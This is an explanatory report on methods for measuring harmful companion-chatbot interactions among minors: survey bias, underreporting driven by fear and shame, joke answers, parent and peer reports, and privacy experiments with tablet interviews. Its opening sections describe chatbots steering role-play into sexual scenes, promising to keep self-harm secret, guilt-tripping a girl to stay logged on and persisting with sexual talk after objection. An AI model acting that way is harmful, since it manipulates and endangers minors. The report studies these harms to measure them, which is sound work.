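# Measuring harmful companion-chatbot interactions among minors who fear punishment for reporting them

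## What has to be counted, and why teenagers hide it

A companion chatbot is one that someone uses as a friend, partner, confidant or role-play character. Companies sell some products for this purpose, such as Character.AI and Replika, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT also becomes a companion chatbot when a teenager confides in it every night. Some of these conversations turn to sex or self-harm, and in some the chatbot pressures the user. Researchers, regulators and the companies want to know how many minors have such conversations. They can ask teenagers directly, ask in ways that hide each person's answer, read what teenagers typed on their phones, count conversations on company servers, pose as minors with test accounts, or collect reported cases. All of these methods are complicated by the fact that many minors have reasons to keep the conversations to themselves, so a low count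 may mean that few conversations happened or that few minors disclosed them.

### Three kinds of harmful interaction

The term *harmful interaction* covers three kinds of exchange between a minor and a chatbot. In a sexual exchange, either side writes sexual talk or role-play. For example, a chatbot might steer an adventure story into a sexual scene. A self-harm-related exchange concerns suicide or deliberate injury, as when a boy writes that he wants to hurt himself and the chatbot promises to keep it secret. In a coercive exchange, one side uses guilt, threats or control to get its way, as when a chatbot tells a girl that she cannot love it if she logs off. "Harmful" refers to the risk in the subject, so an exchange can count even if no one came to harm. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets the number of a crisis line has had a self-harm-related exchange, though it may have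 helped.

A measure of harmful sexual interactions needs to separate them from questions about sexual health. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, excludes educational and clinical talk about sexual health from its definition of sexual misconduct. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to code what 3,363 US children had typed into chatbot apps. Its "sexual content" category includes both the question "What is a condom?" and requests for naked images, so using it to measure harm would count health questions as harmful. The study coded sexual role-play separately, and that category comes much closer to measuring harmful interactions.

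Either the user or the chatbot can start a harmful interaction, and a count that ignores this mixes different problems. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) analysed 10,371 harmful excerpts from Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. It classified them by who initiated the harm and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged it. The chatbot initiates the harm if it sexually harasses a user, for example, and the user initiates it by asking for advice on self-harm. Teenagers experience both kinds. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. One teenager complained that every sweet romance turned dirty fast, while one parent had found a daughter steering the chatbot toward the topics that interested her. A chatbot can also persist after a user objects. An interviewee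 in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) told her companion that she disliked how it constantly turned to sex, and it answered that sexuality was part of its nature.

A regulator needs to know whether the chatbot introduced the material or the minor requested it, because the first points to a fault in the product and the second raises the question of why the product complied. The difference probably also affects how honestly minors answer, since a girl who rejected an advance has less to hide than a girl who asked for one. Telling the two cases apart requires both sides of the conversation. Maheux and colleagues had only what the children typed, and they note that violent messages from children may be reactions to a chatbot that started or escalated the violence. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) argues for coding the user's turn and the chatbot's reply as a pair, because earlier researchers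 had mostly coded the chatbot's behaviour alone.

### Population, period and unit

Prevalence is the share of people in a defined group to whom something happened at least once in a defined period. The percentage can't be interpreted without knowing the group and the period, and the unit of counting has to be a person.

Whether a rate is calculated among internet users or among all children matters most where few children are online. Ghai, Vuorre and colleagues (2026), in *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia*, analysed surveys of 11,912 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in twelve countries. In Ethiopia, 18.6% of them had experienced sexual exploitation or abuse through social media or online games. Only a quarter of Ethiopian children of that age use the internet, so the share among all children was 4.6%. In the Philippines, where 95% are online,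 the rate was 28.6% among internet users and 27.1% among all children.

The same confusion can arise with chatbot statistics. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 US teenagers and found that 47.1% had encountered at least one of thirteen risks in chatbots, including pressure to reveal secrets and encouragement of self-harm. Florida Atlantic University's press release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, describes this as a share of chatbot users in one passage and of "the teens surveyed" in another. If the first is right, the figure is equivalent to about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed, because only 60.2% had ever used a chatbot.

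Converting a monthly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how often the experience recurs in the same people. Suppose 8% of a group of teenagers have an experience in any 30 days. The figure for a year could be anywhere from 8%, if the same teenagers have it every month, to about 96%, if different teenagers have it each month.

How common a behavior appears depends on the unit counted. Maheux and colleagues counted both users and "user-app-days", meaning everything one child typed into one app on one day. Sexual content and sexual role-play involved similar shares of users (15.7% and 16.2%) but very different shares of user-app-days (3.2% and 15.1%). The 527 children with sexual content averaged under three such days each, for a total of 1,370, while the 544 with sexual role-play averaged nearly twelve, for a total of 6,393. A few very heavy users may account for much of the role-play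 total. Companies often count messages instead. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), 0.15% of users active in a week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message figure also includes implicit signs, so the two figures differ in definition as well as in unit.

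### What minors may fear

No one has yet published a survey that asks minors why they hide sexual role-play with a chatbot. The nearest evidence concerns sexual harm by people online. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, recruited adults aged 18 to 28 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked about abuse involving sexual images before they turned 18. For each of 2,522 incidents they had told nobody about, respondents could select any of nine reasons. They selected fear of trouble with the family for 53.9% of incidents, fear of losing a phone or other technology for 41.9%, and fear of trouble with the police for 20.1%. Respondents were recalling events from as long as a decade earlier, and the researchers deliberately over-represented people who had sent or been asked for sexual images. The percentages indicate which fears are common among people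 who tell nobody, but they can't be used to estimate how many people tell nobody.

Teenagers' fear of losing their phones has a basis in what parents do. Of the 139 parenting-forum posts that Berkane and colleagues analyzed, 39% described restricting the child's use and 37% described supervising it, mostly by reading chat logs. Parents blocked Character.AI, deleted apps or cut off the internet, and one asked the forum whether to take the phone away. Another knew that the daughter was deleting her chats. People post in such forums when something has gone wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary families, but the posts do show that some parents respond this way. A minor may also expect a monitoring app to alert a parent, as some apps do.

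Minors who lied about their age to join a platform have another reason not to report a bad experience there, since doing so reveals the lie and they may lose the account. Thorn is an American nonprofit that works against the sexual abuse of children. In a survey of 1,003 minors aged 9 to 17 for its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 47% had joined a platform, website or app before they reached its minimum age, and 63% of those had misrepresented their age to do it. Thorn lists fear of losing access, of getting into trouble and of being blamed for being somewhere they "shouldn't have been" among the reasons children who join underage avoid asking for help. The review *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem* adds that where the law bars young people from a platform, they may fear that the authorities will learn they used it.

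Fear of school discipline is another reason for teenagers to hide these interactions, at least if they used a school laptop or account. How much it matters is unknown, because Mitchell and colleagues did not include it among their nine reasons.

Fear of retaliation, which respondents gave as a reason for 16.5% of the untold incidents, should weaken with a chatbot because there is no abuser to retaliate. Fear of blame should grow, because the teenager is the only person in the log and may expect to take all the blame. Mitchell and colleagues' respondents were more likely to cite trouble with the family as a reason for not telling when an incident had lasted a month or longer, and more likely to cite losing the phone when it had happened four or more times. If the same holds for chatbots, a survey will miss heavy users more often than children who tried it once.

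### Fear, shame, forgetting and seeing no harm

Underreporting means answering "no", or not answering, when the true answer is "yes". Fear is only one of its causes, and a remedy for one cause may not address the others.

Teenagers who fear a consequence need a guarantee that nobody can link their answers to them. Indirect questions provide one because they allow an estimate for the group while hiding each respondent's status. They work only if the teenager understands and believes the guarantee. Shame can keep teenagers quiet even when they expect no consequence. In Mitchell and colleagues' data, embarrassment was a reason for 52.9% of the incidents that went untold, almost as many as fear of the family. An embarrassed respondent may lie simply because someone is listening. Audio computer-assisted self-interview (ACASI) helps by removing the interviewer, so that respondents hear questions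 through headphones and enter their answers alone. Some shame will remain even then, and respondents may still give the answers others would approve of. Survey researchers call the resulting error social desirability bias.

Teenagers may forget an interaction even when their answers are private. One who tried role-play with a chatbot in spring may honestly answer "no" in autumn. Asking about a shorter period reduces this problem, as does using a log, the stored record of what the user typed and sometimes of the chatbot's replies.

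Other teenagers remember the interaction well but see nothing to report. Thorn's *Disclosure and reporting* summarises 2022 survey results in which nearly half of the minors who had not reported a harmful sexual interaction online thought it was not "a big deal". About one in four had felt embarrassed or worried about judgment, and one in five had feared trouble with their family. Mitchell and colleagues found the same attitude most often where the young person had taken the initiative or gone along. Respondents gave "no big deal" as a reason for 52.3% of the undisclosed incidents in which they had shared their own images with someone at least five years older, compared with 19.9% of those in which someone had threatened to spread an image. Sexual role-play that a teenager requested from a chatbot looks more like the image-sharing incidents than the threats. A question about "harmful" or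 "inappropriate" chats would miss many such cases, more than a question about specific acts would.

Figures on how many children tell adults are not a reliable guide to how many would report it in a survey. About half (51%) of the abused children in Ghai and colleagues' data had told nobody, and the most common reason, given for 37.6% of undisclosed incidents, was not knowing where to go or whom to tell. That keeps a child from contacting a helpline but gives no motive to lie on a questionnaire. The same is true of two other reasons on Mitchell and colleagues' list, that nobody could help and that the young person could handle it alone. All of these respondents did tell the researchers. So did the young people surveyed by McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, where 63.3% of those who used chatbots for mental-health advice had told no one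 else. Ghai and colleagues still think that stigma, shame and fear make surveys undercount. None of these studies can show what share of affected children also deny it in a survey.

### Ten thousand invented teenagers

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 teenagers, 800 (8%) had sexual role-play with a chatbot in the past 30 days. When a survey asks all 10,000 directly, 400 of the 800 admit it and the other 400 deny it. None of the remaining 9,200 falsely reports it.

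Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a question identifies, here 50%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out, here 100%. The same two terms describe a classifier, a program that labels conversations by their content. Together with the true prevalence they fix the share of positive results that one should expect:

expected share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

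For the direct question, the formula gives 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.04, or 4%. The second term is zero here, but if just 1% of the 9,200 said yes as a joke, it would add 0.92 points and hide part of the underreporting. When events are very rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. OpenAI compares its own problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, a test that caught every case and wrongly flagged just 1% of healthy people would flag one sick person and about a hundred healthy ones.

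Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 of the teenagers at random and asks them directly. On average 40 will say yes, but one sample might give 35 and another 47. This variation between samples is sampling error. It is usually measured by the standard error, which here is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. Allowing for the fact that the sample is a tenth of the whole group lowers it slightly, from 0.62 to 0.59. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth, here 4% − 8% = −4 points. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error, which here is 16 + 0.4 = 16.4. Its square root, about 4 points, is the typical distance between the survey's result and the truth.

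| Survey | Average estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 asked directly, half of true cases deny | 4% | −4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| All 10,000 asked directly, half of true cases deny | 4% | −4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 asked, everyone honest | 8% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 asked, everyone honest | 8% | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Almost all of the error is bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. A hundred honest answers would give a better estimate than ten thousand guarded ones. In a typical sample of 1,000, the usual margin of error, about two standard errors either way, would run from 2.8% to 5.2%. That range is well below the true 8% because the margin covers only sampling error.

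If 8% of teenagers have had a harmful interaction with a companion chatbot and half of them deny it, a survey will find 4%. A researcher who knew that half deny it could divide 4% by 0.5 to recover the true share, but cannot learn the rate of denial from the survey answers alone. The survey would also find 4% if the true share were 4% and everyone answered honestly, or if it were 16% and three in four of those teenagers denied it.

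## What surveys of teenagers, parents and peers report

Most published figures on minors and chatbots come from direct questions, so answering them reveals the respondent's own experience. American researchers have asked such questions in several large surveys since 2025. Depending on the survey, 17%, 34% or 47% of young users report a bad experience with a chatbot. The researchers reached different children, defined chatbots differently and asked about different experiences. None of them knows how many respondents hid something or made something up.

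### How researchers reach minors

Researchers rarely have a list of teenagers from which to draw a random sample, so they usually go through parents. A survey company recruits adults to a standing panel, often by writing to random postal addresses, and asks those with children for permission to question one of their children. In November 2025, McBain and colleagues used a panel run by the research institute RAND to invite 1,727 people aged 12 to 21. For anyone under 18, an adult in the household gave written consent before the minor agreed to take part. Of those invited, 1,009 (58.4%) answered the online questionnaire.

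McBain and colleagues asked whether respondents had ever turned to a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% had. Of those who had, 28.0% had told a friend, 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor, and 63.3% had told nobody. These last three percentages come from only about 184 respondents, so sampling error alone could move each by five to seven points. The sample also includes adults aged 18 to 21, 24.1% of whom had sought such advice, so the figure for those aged 12 to 17 must be about 16%. Even that figure covers nervousness about an exam as well as thoughts of suicide, so it is weak evidence on self-harm-related exchanges.

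Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, asked more directly about bad experiences. Its survey, reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), covered 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, with 719 from a randomly recruited panel and 341 from a commercial panel that people join by responding to emails, alerts and banners. Among the 758 who had used an AI companion, 34% said they had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did. Most of them said this had happened once or twice, but 6% of all companion users said it happened frequently.

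Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 through their parents in March 2026. It asked the 823 chatbot users among them whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Seventeen percent said yes and 6% preferred not to answer. If everyone who declined had had such an experience, the share would be 23%. Of the children who said yes, 33% had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, 53% had not, and 14% would not say.

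Reaching teenagers through their parents is a drawback in a survey about secrets, because the parent knows that the child is answering questions about AI. In the 2026 survey, the link arrived in the parent's email. Experiments on interview privacy measure how much a parent's knowledge changes the answers. Requiring parental consent can also distort the sample, since a parent who has just found sexual role-play on a child's phone may not want a stranger asking about it. Suppose that, among the 10,000 invented teenagers, the 800 with sexual role-play are half as likely to take part as the others. They would make up 4.2% of the sample instead of 8%, and if half of them denied it, the survey would find 2.1%.

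Panels also leave some children out. McBain and colleagues surveyed only in English. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, explains in its methodology that it covers only teenagers who live with their parents, though the panel it uses lends equipment to households without internet access. Runaways and children in institutions may be at higher risk than the teenagers these surveys reach.

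### Why the percentages do not line up

The surveys disagree even about how many minors use chatbots. Robb and Mann found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI *companion* by May 2025. That autumn, Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages (Hite, 2026, *Understanding Teen Engagement with AI*), and only 64% said they had used any AI chatbot. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the first figure can't be higher than the second unless use fell over the summer. Robb and Mann told respondents that homework helpers did not count but that ChatGPT did if they used it as a companion. They suspect that some teenagers counted ordinary use anyway. Other answers in their survey support this suspicion, since only 33% of teenagers used companions for social interaction or relationships, while 46% saw them as a tool or program.

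Two surveys by the same organisation in the same year can also differ. In March 2026, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 told Common Sense Media that they had used an AI chatbot. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports a later survey of 1,211 children, in which nearly half of that age group had used a chatbot or companion. The later questionnaire was about free time (Common Sense Media, 2026), while the March definition of AI included school apps and academic tutors, so some children may have left out chatbots that they used only for homework. Recruitment may also matter. The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 in schools and found that 90% had used a chatbot (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

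Other discrepancies arise because percentages are shares of different groups. In a 2025 survey of minors aged 9 to 17, 67% had used a chatbot or companion, 21% had asked one for advice on romantic feelings and 18% had sought information on sexual health, according to Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026). For the same survey, Vilcarino's *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (2026) gives the last two figures as 31% and 26% of minors. These are almost certainly shares of chatbot users, because dividing Thorn's 21% and 18% by 0.67 gives 31% and 27%.

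The press release doesn't make clear whether Hinduja and Patchin's 47.1%, the share who reported at least one of thirteen chatbot risks, is out of all the teenagers surveyed or only those who used chatbots. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, takes it to be out of chatbot users, which would make it about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed.

The surveys differ more in how they ask about harm than in how they define chatbots. Questions about discomfort can miss harm because teenagers who enjoy a sexual conversation may feel none. Robb and Mann themselves warn that teenagers may regard unsuitable content as normal. Hinduja and Patchin avoided this problem by listing specific events, but their list extends well beyond this report's definition of harmful interactions. According to Florida Atlantic University, nearly a third of users said a chatbot had asked for personal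 information that made them uncomfortable, 23% felt manipulated or pressured, and 17% said a chatbot had shared false information about them. Between 13% and 19% said a chatbot had encouraged dangerous, illegal or unethical behaviour or self-harm. Most of these items describe the chatbot's actions rather than the user's, so a teenager who asked for sexual role-play and got it could truthfully answer no to them.

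| Survey | Respondents | Experience | Share of users | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Ever felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | about 24% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Chatbot ever said or showed something unsuitable for their age | 17% | about 11% |
| Florida Atlantic University, published 2026 | 3,466 aged 13–17 | At least one of thirteen risks | 47.1% | about 28% |
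| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | not given | 19.2% |
| Thorn, 2025 | over 1,000 aged 9–17 | Used a chatbot for sensitive or personal topics | about 43% | 29% |

Even with every figure converted to the same base, other differences remain. The 24% and 28% in the table come from different questions and include many experiences that have nothing to do with sex, self-harm or coercion. The questions about bad experiences also cover any time in the past, so converting the answers into the share affected in a given month would require knowing how long ago each experience took place.

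Surveys that seem to ask about the same thing can produce very different figures. Eight percent of Robb and Mann's teenagers used companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, more than a third of chatbot users had sought romantic companionship, which is at least a fifth of all the teenagers. For friendship, the corresponding shares are 9% and about 36%. Robb and Mann asked which descriptions on a list fitted the teenager's use, and someone who had flirted with a chatbot once might not have ticked the romantic or flirtatious one. That could explain part of the gap, as could false answers in the larger survey.

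Comparisons over time need the same care. McBain and colleagues describe their 19.2% as a rise of almost half in a year, from the 13.1% in an earlier survey. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) dates the earlier fieldwork to February and March 2025, only eight or nine months before the later survey. The earlier questions referred to generative AI rather than chatbots, and to feeling sad, angry or nervous, without mentioning stress. Part of the earlier sample also came from a different panel. The share of advice-seekers who sought advice at least monthly was 65.5% in the earlier survey and 42.8% in the later one, which is 8.6% and 8.2% of all respondents. The whole increase therefore came from people who seek advice less than once a month, and a small change in wording could easily affect whether they say yes.

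Response rates can mislead in a similar way. Robb and Mann report a cumulative rate of 10.3% for their randomly recruited panel, and McBain and colleagues report 58.4%. The 10.3% is the product of the share of households that joined the panel (26.1%), the share that stayed (77.8%) and the share of invited teenagers who finished the survey (50.5%). The 58.4% covers only the last step, so it should be compared with the 50.5%.

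### Joking and careless answers

Surveys of minors can overcount harmful interactions as well as undercount them, because some teenagers hide the truth and others give false reports. Some pick outrageous answers as a joke, while others click through without reading the questions. The education researcher Joseph Robinson-Cimpian called the jokers "mischievous responders" and warned in 2014 that a few of them can create false differences between groups. For example, a boy who pretends to be gay as a joke may also pretend to be suicidal. Because few respondents are gay, a handful of such boys can noticeably raise the suicide risk that a survey reports for gay teenagers.

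Joking also changes the result for the invented population, where 400 of the 800 teenagers with sexual role-play admit it. If 3% of the other 9,200 say yes as well, they add 276 false cases:

0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 0.0676

The survey now reports about 6.8%, much closer to the true 8% than the 4% it would find if nobody joked. If 4.3% of the unaffected teenagers said yes, their false answers would almost exactly offset the affected teenagers who said no, and any higher rate would make the survey overstate the problem.

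The total improves but the dataset gets worse, because 276 of the 676 teenagers who said yes (41%) had no such experience. Any findings about "affected teenagers", such as their ages or which apps they use, would partly describe teenagers who said yes as a joke. Suppose half the population are boys, boys and girls are equally affected, and all the false answers come from boys. Then 9.5% of boys and 4% of girls would say yes, and the researcher would conclude that boys face more than twice the risk.

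Removing the jokers would correct that comparison but spoil the total, since the survey would be back at about 4%. To correct both errors, the researcher can rearrange the formula for the expected share:

prevalence = (observed share − false-yes rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-yes rate)

The false-yes rate is 1 minus the specificity. With the correct sensitivity (0.5) and false-yes rate (0.03), the estimated prevalence is (0.0676 − 0.03) ÷ (0.5 − 0.03) = 0.08. The estimate depends heavily on both rates, and neither can be worked out from the answers to an ordinary survey alone.

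| True cases who admit it | Unaffected teenagers who say yes | True share implied by an observed 6.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 3% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 8.0% |

Survey companies mostly screen out careless respondents, so a respondent who reads every question but gives joke answers will pass. They removed 11 interviews from Robb and Mann's survey because the teenager had skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the median time or given the same answer throughout every grid. They removed 10 from Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, eight because the child's age or gender was missing and two because the respondent finished too quickly. The questionnaire for Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) contains attention checks, and its introduction warns that respondents who fail them will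 not be paid.

The warning may also frighten honest respondents. The introduction promises complete anonymity but adds that the lab will report failed responses to the survey company, which may log them on the respondent's profile. A teenager worried about being identified could reasonably doubt that promise.

Detecting teenagers who give false answers as a joke requires a different check. Robinson-Cimpian's approach uses rare answers unrelated to the subject, such as an extreme height. One unusual answer is probably true, but a respondent who gives several is probably joking. The researcher removes such respondents step by step and watches whether the finding shrinks. If a difference disappears after 1% of the sample is removed, joking respondents probably produced it. The method can mistake an unusual but honest teenager for a joker, which is a reason to report the results with and without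 the removed respondents.

Hinduja and Patchin's results are an obvious candidate for this test. Florida Atlantic University's account of the study describes no screen for joking or careless answers. Thirteen-year-olds reported more harm than older teenagers in several categories, including encouragement of self-harm, although they were about as likely to have used a chatbot. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and younger boys are the group many teachers would first suspect of giving joke answers.

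These differences may also have innocent explanations. Boys may simply use chatbots more. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), 42% of American boys who had used chatbots did so daily, compared with 30% of girls, and 40% of boys and 23% of girls often used them for role-play. Thirteen-year-olds may find a request for personal information more upsetting than 17-year-olds do. But Common Sense Media found a different pattern by age. In its survey, 16% of users aged 9 to 12 had come across unsuitable content, compared with 13% of those aged 13 to 15 and 21% of those aged 16 and 17. Because the survey questions differed, this weakens the case for a special danger at 13 but does not rule it out.

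One result in Hinduja and Patchin's survey is evidence against many teenagers having answered as a joke. Heterosexual teenagers reported more harm than others, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found the opposite. Jokers who falsely claimed to be gay and ticked every harm would have raised the harm reported by non-heterosexual teenagers. But teenagers who joked only about chatbots would not have had this effect, so the evidence on joking is inconclusive.

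Careless answers could inflate the 47.1% more than joking does, because that figure counts anyone who said yes to at least one of thirteen items. A joker who ticks all thirteen adds one person to the count, while thirteen mistaken answers from different users could add up to thirteen people. If 1% of unaffected users wrongly said yes to each item, and their mistakes were independent, 12% of them would be counted as harmed. At 2% per item, 23% would be. The results for single items are less vulnerable. If 3% of users ticked everything for fun, removing them would lower a reported 13% to about 10%. So the 13–19% who reported encouragement of harmful behaviour are unlikely to be mostly jokers, but the figure can't be treated as a minimum.

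### What parents know

Surveying parents avoids teenagers' joke answers and some of their fear of answering, but parents can report only what they have noticed or been told. Pew surveyed both teenagers and their parents for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). While 64% of the teenagers had used chatbots, only 51% of parents said that their child did, according to *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots*. Another 18% of parents said no, over a quarter were unsure, and 4% had never heard of chatbots.

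If every parent who said yes was right, the 13-point gap consists of teenagers whose parents missed their use, about a fifth of all users. The true number could be larger, because some parents may have said yes about a child who has never used a chatbot, and each such mistake offsets a parent who missed real use. To find out how often parent and child disagreed, researchers have to compare the answers within each family, not just the two totals.

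Parents probably know much less about harmful chatbot interactions than about whether their children use chatbots. A father may see ChatGPT open on a laptop without knowing what his son asks it at night. If the 800 hypothetical teenagers confided in adults as often as the advice-seekers in McBain and colleagues' study did, 16.4% of them, or 131, would have told a parent, teacher or doctor. Even if every parent answered a survey honestly, it would find a prevalence of at most 1.3% from what their children had told them. The figure would be higher if some parents read chat logs, and lower if some were ashamed of not having supervised their child, since adults also give socially desirable answers.

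### What friends report

Friends often know more than parents do, and a teenager has less to fear from reporting someone else's behaviour. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, while the reported rate for peers was about 90%. From the students' explanations of the gap, the researchers concluded that the wish to look good was a key reason students understated their own use.

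If the 90% estimate were accurate and nobody falsely claimed to use AI, a third of the users would be hiding it. But the students may have been guessing, and may have guessed too high because classmates using ChatGPT in the library are more memorable than classmates reading a book. If the true rate were 75%, only a fifth of users would be hiding it. Another limitation is that the participants were adults, who were probably worried about being accused of cheating. The study is good evidence that people understate their AI use even when the stakes are modest, but its 30-point gap can't be used to correct surveys of minors who fear losing their phones.

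Some surveys combine self-reports and peer reports by asking about "you or someone you know". In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, found that about 19% of high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. This wording lets students say yes without revealing whether the relationship was their own, but it also lets every friend who hears of a relationship report it. If each student knew about the romantic lives of ten friends, and these relationships were spread randomly among students, a true rate of 1.9% would produce the 19% figure. If friends rarely heard about such relationships, the true rate would have to be higher than 1.9%.

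In the invented population, the result of a survey that asks about "you or a friend" depends heavily on how many friends teenagers tell. Suppose that 28% of the 800 teenagers with sexual role-play tell friends about it, the same share as among McBain and colleagues' advice-seekers. If each of these 224 teenagers tells two friends, 448 friends know. A survey of all 10,000 teenagers then gets up to 848 yeses (8.5%), 400 from teenagers admitting their own role-play and 448 from friends. That is close to the true 8% only by luck. If each of the 224 told five friends, the survey could find 15.2%, although still only 8% had sexual role-play.

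A researcher can remove the double counting by asking separately about friends, then asking each respondent who knows of a case how many other friends know about it. A case known to two friends counts as half a case in each friend's answer. In the example, this reduces the 448 reports to 224 teenagers, or 2.2% of the population. The method works only if respondents know who else has heard the secret, and it doesn't correct for guesses or rumours. The other 576 teenagers told no friend, so a survey of friends cannot count them.

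## How privacy during a survey changes what children disclose

If teenagers have told nobody about an experience, only they can report it. Researchers can make reporting easier by changing who hears the answers, and they have tested such changes by randomly assigning children to different kinds of interview. Nearly all of these experiments concern violence and sexual abuse, and none concerns chatbots. They can show whether children disclose more when fewer people hear their answers, and the same test would work for chatbots. Their results can't be used to estimate how much a chatbot survey undercounts, because a child assaulted by a teacher fears different things from a teenager who asked a chatbot for sexual role-play.

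The evidence is also thin. *Increasing Disclosure of School-Related Gender-Based Violence* (Tanton, Bhatia and colleagues, 2023) screened 28,780 records for research on how the method of asking affects what children and young people disclose, and kept 14 studies. Only four collected data in schools or asked about violence there. In those four, measured prevalence differed between methods by 0 to more than 500%.

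### Tablets and headphones in Malawi

The largest experiment with young children is reported in *Advancing the Measurement of Violence in and Around Schools* (Smarrelli, Kadzamira and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew 6,009 children aged 8 to 12 from the registers of 251 primary schools in Malawi and interviewed 5,982 of them. They randomly assigned each child to one of four groups, which differed in method (face to face or ACASI) and place (home or school). In the face-to-face groups, an interviewer of the child's own sex asked the questions and recorded the answers. In the ACASI groups, each child heard the questions in a recorded voice of their own sex and answered by touching pictures on a tablet. The interviewer first took the child through practice questions and then stayed nearby to help. For both methods, interviewers had to find a spot where nobody could overhear.

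The questions on sexual violence covered acts by other pupils or by adults in or around the school, from sexual comments to forced sex, at any time in the child's life. Nearly 31% of children reported some when surveyed with a tablet at school, compared with 14% when interviewed face to face at home, which is how major international surveys ask about sexual violence.

| Interview | Reported sexual violence | After correction for misunderstood questions | Cost per child |
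|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face at home | 14.1% | 13.0% | about $64 |
| Face to face at school | 21.9% | 20.1% | $60 |
| Tablet at home | 26.9% | 23.2% | $65 |
| Tablet at school | 30.8% | 26.8% | $61 |

Reports of sexual violence by adults rose most, proportionally, from 3.8% face to face at home to about 19% with a tablet at home and 21% with a tablet at school. Tablets also increased reports of other kinds of violence in both places. Reports of humiliation or threats by school staff went from 23% to 44%, and reports of corporal punishment from 47% to 56%. Corporal punishment is common and widely accepted in Malawi, so children probably had less reason to hide it. With the tablet, reports of sexual violence rose about 7 percentage points more among boys than among girls.

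The effect of place surprised the researchers because the violence had happened at or near school, so children might have felt safer at home. They think the children worried more about their families overhearing. The homes had two rooms on average, and 87% of the home interviews took place at the front door or on the veranda. Half of the school interviews took place outdoors, mostly in the yard, where a child could see that nobody was close. Zhu, Seya and colleagues found a similar fear in *Experiences of participation in a population-based survey on violence*, which analysed private face-to-face interviews with 18,608 people aged 13 to 24 in four countries. Between 3.0% and 17.1% had been afraid that someone might hear their answers and hurt or embarrass them. In every country, the odds of this fear were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high among those who reported sexual violence as among those who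 did not.

Smarrelli and colleagues recorded costs, which none of the studies in Tanton and colleagues' review had reported. A tablet interview cost about $1 more per child than a face-to-face one, mainly because of the recordings and headphones, while interviewing at school saved about $4 in transport. A tablet interview at school therefore cost about $3 less than the usual face-to-face interview at home, and more than twice as many children reported sexual violence in it. The cost of an interview for each percentage-point rise in reported sexual violence was $3.67 for tablets at school, $5.10 for tablets at home and $7.69 for face-to-face interviews at school.

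Children also made more mistakes with the tablet. Two questions checked their attention by asking whether they agreed that "My teacher is older than me" and whether 1+1=3. Of the children interviewed face to face at home, 9% failed at least one check, and the rate was 3 to 5 points higher among those using a tablet. Counsellors who met 1,566 of the children after the survey judged that about 10% of them had misunderstood a question, and misunderstandings were about 6 points more common among tablet users. Most concerned forced sex, which some children had taken to include forced touching. Adults' questionnaires have the same weakness. UNICEF's *Collecting Data on Sexual Violence against Children in Surveys* (2026) notes that most of the widely used questionnaires ask about "sex" or "sexual intercourse", words that may mean different things to different respondents. Privacy does not make an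 unclear question clearer, and it removes the interviewer who might have noticed the confusion.

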